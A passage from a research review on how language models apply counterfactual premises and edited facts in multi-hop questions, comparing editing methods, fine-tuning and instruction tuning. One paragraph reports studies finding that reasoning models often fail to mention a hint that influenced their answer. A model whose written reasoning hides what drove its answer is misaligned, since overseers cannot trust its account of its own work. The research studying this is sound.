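The scores below were measured with one question's edits at a time. They come from the uncorrected benchmark, so MeLLo's scores differ from those above.

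| Model and method | Counterfactual edits, answer | Counterfactual edits, every hop | Real changes, answer | Real changes, every hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, MeLLo | 33.6 | 9.9 | 97.7 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, PokeMQA | 44.1 | 30.6 | 75.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 57.4 | 28.8 | 88.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-3.5, PokeMQA | 67.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |

The highest answer score in the table, 97.7 percent, comes with almost no correct chains. In one example of how this can happen, GPT-3.5 was asked for the head of state of the country the band Buckcherry comes from. The model correctly gave the United States as its tentative answer to the first sub-question. The retrieval program then returned the edit that the head of state of the United States is Joe Biden. The model wrote that this did not contradict its answer, recorded "Joe Biden" as the answer to the question about the country, and stopped.

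The model produced the right name by copying. Hop-wise accuracy detects this, but the measure is strict. The chain contained the correct country but failed because the model recorded the wrong item for that step. A low score can therefore reflect untidy chains as well as false ones.

### Worked examples of a chain

RippleCoT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, puts worked examples in front of the question. Each has a new fact, a question, a "thought" that goes through the hops, and an answer. In one, the new fact makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the thought adds from general knowledge that Dawkins is a citizen of the United Kingdom. The paper compares this with two simpler prompts on the counterfactual questions of *MQuAKE*:

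| Prompt | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that" and the new facts | 67.2 | 20.6 |
| "Think step by step" after the question | 59.3 | 20.0 |
| Five worked examples (RippleCoT) | 81.7 | 87.3 |

Neither model improved when asked to write out the steps, but both improved when shown examples of the steps. Vicuna needed several examples and scored only 51.9 percent with one. Larger models depended less on the examples. GPT-4o scored 79.1 percent with "Think step by step" and 87.9 percent with RippleCoT's examples.

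It is less clear how much of this is reasoning from a premise. The worked examples come from the same benchmark as the test questions, so they also show the model the expected form of the answer. An answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the output, which favours written steps that restate the new facts. Some prompts also supply every fact needed to reach the answer. One gives the facts that Lou Pearlman is a citizen of India and that the capital of India is Taloga, followed by a question about the capital of Pearlman's country.

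### When the chain returns to Paris

If a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asks which country it is in, a model may write that the tower is in Paris, that Paris is in France, and that the answer is therefore France. The only mistake is that the first statement contradicts the prompt. A reader who checked each step against an encyclopedia would miss it, because both statements are true in reality and the conclusion follows from them.

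If the premise is "Paris is in Italy", the same chain goes wrong one step later. The step that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris is still correct, but the next step, that Paris is in France, contradicts the premise.

In *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, Zhang (2024) found such chains with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. The questions came from QASC, a set of two-hop science questions with eight options each. For example, one question asks which option is an aquatic animal, and the context includes the facts that all cnidarians are aquatic and that jellyfish are cnidarians. Zhang made a context counterfactual by replacing the correct answer in it with one of the wrong options.

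Each prompt began with four worked examples, whose contexts were either all factual or all counterfactual. Each test had about 100 questions. The paper's table puts the worked examples in columns and the test questions in rows. These are easy to mix up, so the table below labels them in full.

| Test questions | Factual worked examples | Counterfactual worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Factual context | 97% correct | 91% correct |
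| Counterfactual context | 75% correct, 20% stale | 74% correct, 19% stale |

With a counterfactual context, about a fifth of the answers would have been right before the change. Zhang read the reasoning chains behind these answers and found that in all of them the model had written the true fact, which was no longer in the context, and had reasoned correctly from it. Counterfactual worked examples did not reduce the number of these answers.

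The 75 percent is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the changed context always contains the expected answer, which a model could copy without reasoning. The 20 percent is more informative, because in those cases the model returned to a fact that the text no longer supported, even though copying from the text would have given the right option.

Worked examples can also cause errors. Zhang also used short texts about which animals fear which, and made half of the questions unanswerable. When the worked examples reversed the usual facts, such as by stating that cats are afraid of mice, the model applied those statements to 72 percent of the unanswerable questions, even though the texts for these questions were ordinary. A prompt like RippleCoT's, which contains many premises from other examples, carries the same risk when the text doesn't answer the question.

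A wrong step also affects what comes after it. In the tower question, once the model writes "Paris", that word is closer to the end of the text than "Rome". Feng and colleagues traced every required fact through models' chains. Depending on the subject, 7.9 to 14.6 percent of the facts were the first that a chain got wrong or left out, and 7.6 to 32.2 percent were lost after an earlier error.

### Reason-KE and the value of sorting facts

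*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* tries to prevent such errors with Reason-KE, a method that fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1. The trained model restates the new facts, judges whether each is relevant, decides which to apply, and then reasons to the answer. It averaged 90.2 percent accuracy across three levels of irrelevant facts.

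The most useful comparison in the paper is with a model trained to give only the answer:

| Irrelevant facts in the prompt | Full chain | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 92.0 |
| Fewer | 89.2 | 50.6 |
| More | 87.5 | 38.4 |

When the prompt contained no irrelevant facts, writing out the steps added less than 2 points. The steps helped by separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones, which the model trained only on answers did badly.

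Copying alone can't explain the 92.0 percent. In 1,852 of the 3,000 questions, the answer is also the new object of an edit. Even if the model got all of these right, it would have needed about 79 percent of the others to reach its score. It may have combined premises with stored facts inside its layers, but it may also have memorized some of the direct answers. The paper says that its training and test sets do not overlap, but Zhong and colleagues drew the 3,000 test questions from the same 9,218 that the training data came from. Unless the researchers removed the test questions first, the model could have seen some of them in training.

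Training on chains did not stop the reversions either. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chain that goes from NASA to Houston despite an edit that contradicts this. They suspect that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the format of a chain, so they added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and tried two kinds of reward.

Rewarding only the final answer improved the answers but left the chains with a hop accuracy of 19 percent. The paper's related hop score checks whether a chain has as many sub-questions as the question has hops. If hop accuracy means the same, about four in five chains had the wrong number of steps, though the steps themselves could still be correct. The average score rose to 95.5 percent with the other reward, which also included the number of sub-questions, their similarity to reference sub-questions, and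 the share of correct intermediate answers.

### What reasoning models do with a premise they know to be false

Reasoning models write longer chains of thought, which gives them more room to detect that a premise is false. They can then use the premise anyway to answer the question, explicitly reject it, or revert to the stored fact without indicating the change.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 read a passage containing a false answer, wrote that it conflicted with what it knew, and then deferred to the user's information. Across 100 questions, it gave the false answer 78 percent of the time, the same rate as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Long reasoning seems to have made the conflict visible without changing how often the model followed the passage. However, the passages contained all of these answers, so the test measures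 whether a model repeats a false fact, not whether it reasons from one.

Longer thinking helped some models on multi-hop questions and hurt others. Feng and colleagues also compared answers with and without extended thinking when the prompt supplied the missing facts. They treat o4-mini as the thinking counterpart of GPT-4.1-mini because the two seem to have the same factual knowledge.

| Model | Answer correct, without | Answer correct, with | Answer and reasoning correct, without | Answer and reasoning correct, with |
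|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion weights | 90.9 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-3, 4 billion | 94.1 | 63.4 | 80.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 91.6 | 93.7 | 77.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini | 93.7 | 93.8 | 70.8 | 79.6 |

Thinking clearly harmed the smallest Qwen model, which lost 40 points on answers alone, but the fall from 83.6 to 6.4 percent probably exaggerates the harm. On mathematics, thinking raised the same model's correct answers from 57.6 to 75.6 percent, while the share of its solutions that contained every required fact dropped from 66.8 to 19.3 percent. Since it solved more problems, the model was probably still using the necessary steps but no longer spelling them out in the text that the judge read.

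These facts are real updates, so a model that treats them as news has no reason to reject them. GPT-5's scores near 50 percent on causal questions suggest that premises contradicting what a model has learned are harder. None of these studies measured how often a reasoning model accepts, rejects or silently replaces such a premise, and all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Reading the chains would not give a complete count, because models don't always write down what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often reasoning models mention a hint in the prompt that influenced their answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8 percent of cases. An earlier study found only 39 percent for the same model, a difference that *Lie to Me* attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of a mention. A premise about the Eiffel Tower is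 at least as explicit as a hint, but a model that answers "France" may still not say why it set the premise aside.

### "Imagine that" and "according to the text"

Experimenters introduce premises in different words, and few have tested whether the words matter. Zhao and colleagues compare "Imagine that", which introduces a premise, with "Think step by step", which is an instruction to reason in steps. On questions from RippleEdits, Vicuna scored 82.0 percent with "Imagine that" and 43.2 percent with "Think step by step", while GPT-J scored 26.1 percent and 30.2 percent, respectively. The effect of a phrase therefore depends on the model, but these scores don't isolate the effect of how a premise is worded, because only one of the phrases introduces a premise.

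The nearest evidence comes from questions about a single fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a question-and-answer format with "Of course" could switch a model's answers almost entirely from the capital given in the prompt to the stored one. On multi-hop questions, the two usual phrases could each cause a different problem. "According to the text" signals that the model should follow the premise, but also implies that the text contains the answer. If the question asks for a country, "Paris is in Italy" does contain it, but "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't, and a model that keeps strictly to the text might reply that no country is mentioned. "Imagine that" allows the model to use stored facts, but it may abstain because it treats the whole scenario as fiction.

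The wording "Suppose the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome and everything else were as it is" should avoid both problems. To test this, researchers would need to put the same first-hop and second-hop premises into all three wordings and score abstentions separately.

The position of the premise also matters. Feng and colleagues mention that in early experiments, facts worked better when placed after the question than before it, though they give no figures. They suggest that seeing the question first helps the model identify which facts to attend to.

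### What a correct chain is evidence of

If a model writes that the tower is in Rome, that Rome is in Italy and that the answer is Italy, it has repeated the premise and recalled one stored fact, each of which is a one-hop task. This is good evidence that the model can apply the premise when it writes out the steps, which is what most users need, but poor evidence that it would answer "Italy" directly, because it would then have to connect the tower to Italy without first writing "Rome".

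A correct answer that follows written steps does not show that the steps produced it. Zhang tested a model on questions whose solutions branch, so that a step may need several earlier conclusions at once. The model answered 56 percent of them correctly, but none of its written solutions was correct. The correct answers must have come from something other than sound written steps, such as words that the question shares with the text.

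An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing one of them. After the model writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the experimenter replaces "Rome" with "Madrid" and lets the model continue. If the model then answers "Spain", the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers "Italy", it either took the country from the premise or determined the answer before writing the step. Only a separate test in which the model answers directly can show whether it also uses the premise without writing out steps.

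## Can training teach a model when a premise applies?

Asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model should answer "Italy" if the prompt moves the tower to Rome, but still answer "France" if the prompt moves New York to Canada. Fine-tuning on examples of both cases ought to teach it the difference. Testing this requires knowing exactly which facts the model has learned, and nobody knows that about a commercial model. Yamin and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world. They took the world's design from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models learn to combine stored facts.

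### Learning two hops in an invented world

Wang and colleagues use a random graph as the world. In one experiment, it has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each leading to another entity picked at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. The names are arbitrary symbols, so a model can't guess an answer from general knowledge.

The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. They then tested it on the remaining two-hop facts.

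After about 14,000 training steps, the model could complete more than 99 percent of the facts it had trained on. Its accuracy on unseen two-hop facts had never exceeded 9.2 percent, so it had mostly memorized. The researchers kept training for around 50 times as long, and accuracy on the unseen facts rose to almost 100 percent, a kind of late improvement called grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain it by how much a model has to store. Suppose there are $N$ single facts and the training data contains $\varphi$ two-hop facts for each of them. A model that memorizes must store both kinds. A model that reasons needs at most two copies of each single fact, one in its lower layers for the first hop and one in its upper layers for the second:

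$$N_{\text{memorize}} = (1 + \varphi)N, \qquad N_{\text{reason}} \le 2N$$

In this experiment $\varphi$ was 7.2, so memorizing took at least four times as much storage. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller and in the long run favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the improvement come earlier, and so did a higher $\varphi$. With 18 two-hop facts for each single fact ($\varphi = 18$), the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on unseen two-hop facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the graph while keeping $\varphi$ the same did not have this effect.

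The improvement did not extend to facts that never appeared in a two-hop training example. The researchers had set aside 5 percent of the single facts in this way, and the model learned them individually but still could not combine them after 2 million steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a second copy, since nothing in the training led the model to store these facts in its upper layers too. Balesni and colleagues found the same limit in large models tested on chains whose facts had appeared only one at a time in fine-tuning.

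### Fine-tuning on three kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues trained their transformers in this way until the models correctly answered more than 99 percent of unseen two-hop questions. The models could therefore combine two facts without writing the middle step, so a lack of that ability can't explain later failures with a premise.

They then put a counterfactual premise in front of each question and fine-tuned the model on equal shares of first-hop, second-hop and irrelevant premises. The first entities in these questions came from 20 percent of the graph's entities.

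At first the model only copied from the premise, which is enough for second-hop items. With more training, according to Yamin and colleagues, it improved from poor to good on first-hop premises but got worse on second-hop ones. The size of this decline is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, groups both kinds of relevant premise together and reports that accuracy on them rose quickly to a high level, which makes a large drop on either kind unlikely.

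The model never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, although they made up a third of its training examples. The correct answer to these questions is the one the model would have given before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had made it worse at something it could already do.

The model may have learned to treat the new object in any premise as the bridge entity and to make the second hop from there. Given the premise that the tower is in Rome, it would look up the country of Rome and answer correctly. Given that Paris is in Italy, it would look up the country of Italy, and given that New York is in Canada, the country of Canada. This rule would explain why second-hop accuracy fell while first-hop accuracy rose. One could test this by checking whether each wrong answer is the entity reached by applying the second relation to the premise's new object.

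The failure is surprising because the model could have distinguished most irrelevant premises from first-hop ones just by checking whether the premise shared a name with the question. Yamin and colleagues found the same shortcut at several learning rates, so a badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain it.

### Had the model forgotten its facts?

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages what a model learned before. That could explain the poor results on irrelevant premises, where the model has to recall both facts from memory. To test this, Yamin and colleagues gave the model another new task without premises. The model had to write out the chain of relations and entities from the first entity to the last. It learned the task quickly and reached 100 percent accuracy on the test questions.

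Fine-tuning itself therefore doesn't erase the facts, and a new answer format doesn't prevent the model from recalling them. But the prompts in this task contained no premises, so the task can't show whether the mere presence of one confuses the model. The earlier version of the paper reports a control for this, in which a model fine-tuned only on items with irrelevant premises reached nearly perfect accuracy on such items. A model can evidently learn to ignore every premise or to apply every premise, but it didn't learn to choose between the two.

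Neither control rules out a narrower kind of forgetting, in which practice at overriding stored facts damages those same facts. Yamin and colleagues consider this likely. The good results on first-hop premises show that many second links survived, because the model had to recall them to answer. Those results don't show whether the first links survived, because a first-hop premise makes the stored first link unnecessary. With a second-hop premise, the model can copy the answer from the premise. It has to recall the first link only when the premise is irrelevant, and it failed on those questions. Asking the fine-tuned model the same questions without a premise would show whether it had lost the fact or wrongly applied the premise.

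Models in this kind of world can also grok, meaning that they seem unable to generalize, then do so after dozens of times as much training. A low score at the end of fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that the selective rule is hard to learn, but weaker evidence that more fine-tuning would never produce it.

### Premises from the start of training

Yamin and colleagues had more success when they mixed counterfactual examples into the original training instead of adding them afterwards. The examples covered 20 percent of the links in the graph. Accuracy then approached 100 percent even on the kind of premise the model handled worst, so the model had learned when to apply a premise and when to ignore it.

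The training worked with or without a special token marking the counterfactual examples, but the model learned faster with one. The token marks what follows as a supposition rather than a fact to store. The word "suppose" might serve a similar purpose in ordinary text, although it also introduces suggestions and true assumptions. Many false statements also have no such marker.

The paper's discussion warns that this kind of training can harm factual performance, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. A plot in the earlier version shows the model learning ordinary facts more slowly when marked counterfactual examples are mixed in. Slower learning matters in a training run that takes months, but it doesn't mean that the trained model will be less accurate about facts. The later version repeats the warning, but its account of the experiment adds only a possible cause, that the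 two tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions.

### How ordinary instruction tuning can weaken the prompt

After training a commercial model to predict text, developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, a stage known as instruction tuning. Many of these instructions come with a text to work from, so one would expect models to get better at following the prompt.

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that during instruction tuning, models at first get better at following prompts that contradict their stored facts, then get worse. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B throughout tuning. When they tuned Llama 2 on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30 to 60 percent and later dropped to around 35. On questions about invented world events, it rose from 40 to almost 90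 percent before it declined. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving, so a developer who watched only those would not notice the decline. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritize the supplied text didn't prevent it.

To find the cause, they removed different examples from another dataset, Alpaca, and tuned Llama 2 on what was left:

| Training examples | Answers that follow the prompt |
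|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | rise, then fall |
| Without examples that name countries or capitals | rise, then fall |
| Only examples that include a text, about 30 percent | rise, then fall |
| Without the quarter that is easiest to answer when the text is missing | rise, then barely fall |

The second row matters because its test asked about capitals. The model was not just memorizing true capitals from the tuning data. The last row points to examples in which the text is redundant. One asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career, which a model that knows the answer can ignore.

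Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by which errors drive the training. At the start, the model makes its largest errors on examples that it can answer only from the text, so training pushes it to attend to the text. Once it handles those, most of the remaining error comes from the redundant examples. The model can reduce that error further by relying on its memory, and its attention shifts back. If $c$ is the answer in the prompt and $a$ the stored one, they follow the ratio

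$$M = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + P(a)}$$

and prove that it is higher after the first training step than either before it or after the second. The proof concerns a transformer with a single layer, in which only the attention weights change and the learning rate has a suitable value. It shows that the mechanism is possible, while the filtering experiments are the better evidence that it operates in real models.

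One remedy is to add counterfactual examples to the training data, such as a text in which Chiang Mai is the capital of Thailand, so that relying on memory gives a wrong answer. This helped with biographies with swapped names and achievements, which resemble the added examples. The improvement didn't carry over to a task that asks the model to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Changing only the weights that determine where attention goes also showed some promise, but it lowered scores on standard benchmarks.

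In all of these tests, the expected answer appears in the prompt and following the prompt is always correct, so a model that copied every premise would get a perfect score. The experiments measure how strongly the prompt influences a model's answers. They don't measure whether the model can tell when a premise applies, which it also needs to learn.

### Training models to pick the relevant fact

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to restore or strengthen a model's use of the prompt. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that instruction tuning can make models worse at using a text the user supplies. They identify the training examples that depend on such a text and add an indicator to them, much as Yamin and colleagues marked their counterfactual examples. Their 2024 preprint reports that these text-dependent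 examples are rare in all three instruction datasets they examined. The indicator improved results on reading tasks such as SQuAD, where the answer is in the passage. These tasks reward a model for using the text but don't penalize it for using a false statement that doesn't apply.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) goes further in the same direction by training models on counterfactual passages so that they rely on retrieved evidence over their memory. This should reduce stale answers, but it doesn't obviously train models to recall the fact that the passage leaves out. With a first-hop premise, the answer depends on that fact.

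Methods that make the model choose among facts come closer to teaching it when a premise applies. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), a language model writes training examples that extract the relevant edit from a longer text and then reason from it to the answer. The paper defines the task so that there is always a relevant edit to extract, and the prompt that produces the multi-hop chains requires strict adherence to the edited facts. A model trained this way practises finding the right premise, but not recognising when there is none.

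Reason-KE, the fine-tuning method described earlier, has Qwen2.5-7B judge each fact before using it, and its tests do include irrelevant facts. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* also reports results for a version trained without any irrelevant facts. On the questions with the most irrelevant facts, that version scored 86.2 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the full method. So the model hardly needed examples of irrelevant facts to learn to reject them. Having to write a judgment about each fact seems to have been enough. The small transformers answered directly, so they never had to write such judgments.

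The same paper splits its results by how many of a question's facts were edited. Without irrelevant facts in the prompt, Reason-KE correctly answered 89.8 percent of questions with one edit, 97.0 percent with two, and 95.0 percent with three or four. With fewer edits, the model must recall more of the chain from memory, so this is roughly what we would expect if remembered facts are harder to use than edited ones. However, the groups also differ in their mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions.

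But Reason-KE's irrelevant facts always accompany at least one relevant edit, so the model never gets a prompt in which every premise is irrelevant and the original answer is right. A model that always applies the best-fitting premise could pass, but it would fail on New York and Canada. Singh's change to the editing benchmarks, which removes the relevant edit from about half of the questions, would be easy to add to this evaluation.

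Another approach is to score both abilities together. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, fine-tune models to answer causal questions and propose measures that balance factual and counterfactual accuracy. This makes it harder for a method to score well by improving one at the expense of the other. A factual question without a premise is still easier than one that follows an irrelevant premise, which the model has to ignore.

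### From a random graph to a commercial model

The small transformers applied premises too often, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 had most trouble with premises that contradict stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues hypothesize that this is because developers train commercial models to be factual, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that even without special training for truthfulness, instruction tuning will push a model back towards its memory if the data contains enough texts that repeat what the model already knows. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training had opposite effects in Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

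Other differences between the two settings could matter as much. A commercial model's training data states that Paris is in France in many different wordings, along with many facts that depend on it, whereas each link in the random graph is independent of the others. Overriding one of these links may therefore be easier than overriding what a large model has learned about Paris. Large models are also trained on novels, thought experiments and exam questions that ask the reader to suppose something false. This gives them some version of the mixed training that worked in the small models, though without a consistent marker and in unknown amounts.

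Fine-tuning on causal questions affected the two larger models differently. Llama 3.1 8B got worse at handling irrelevant premises, a result that Yamin and colleagues compare with that of their small transformers, but GPT-4o did not. The difference in model size could explain this, but so could the fine-tuning method, since the researchers trained only a small set of added weights for Llama.
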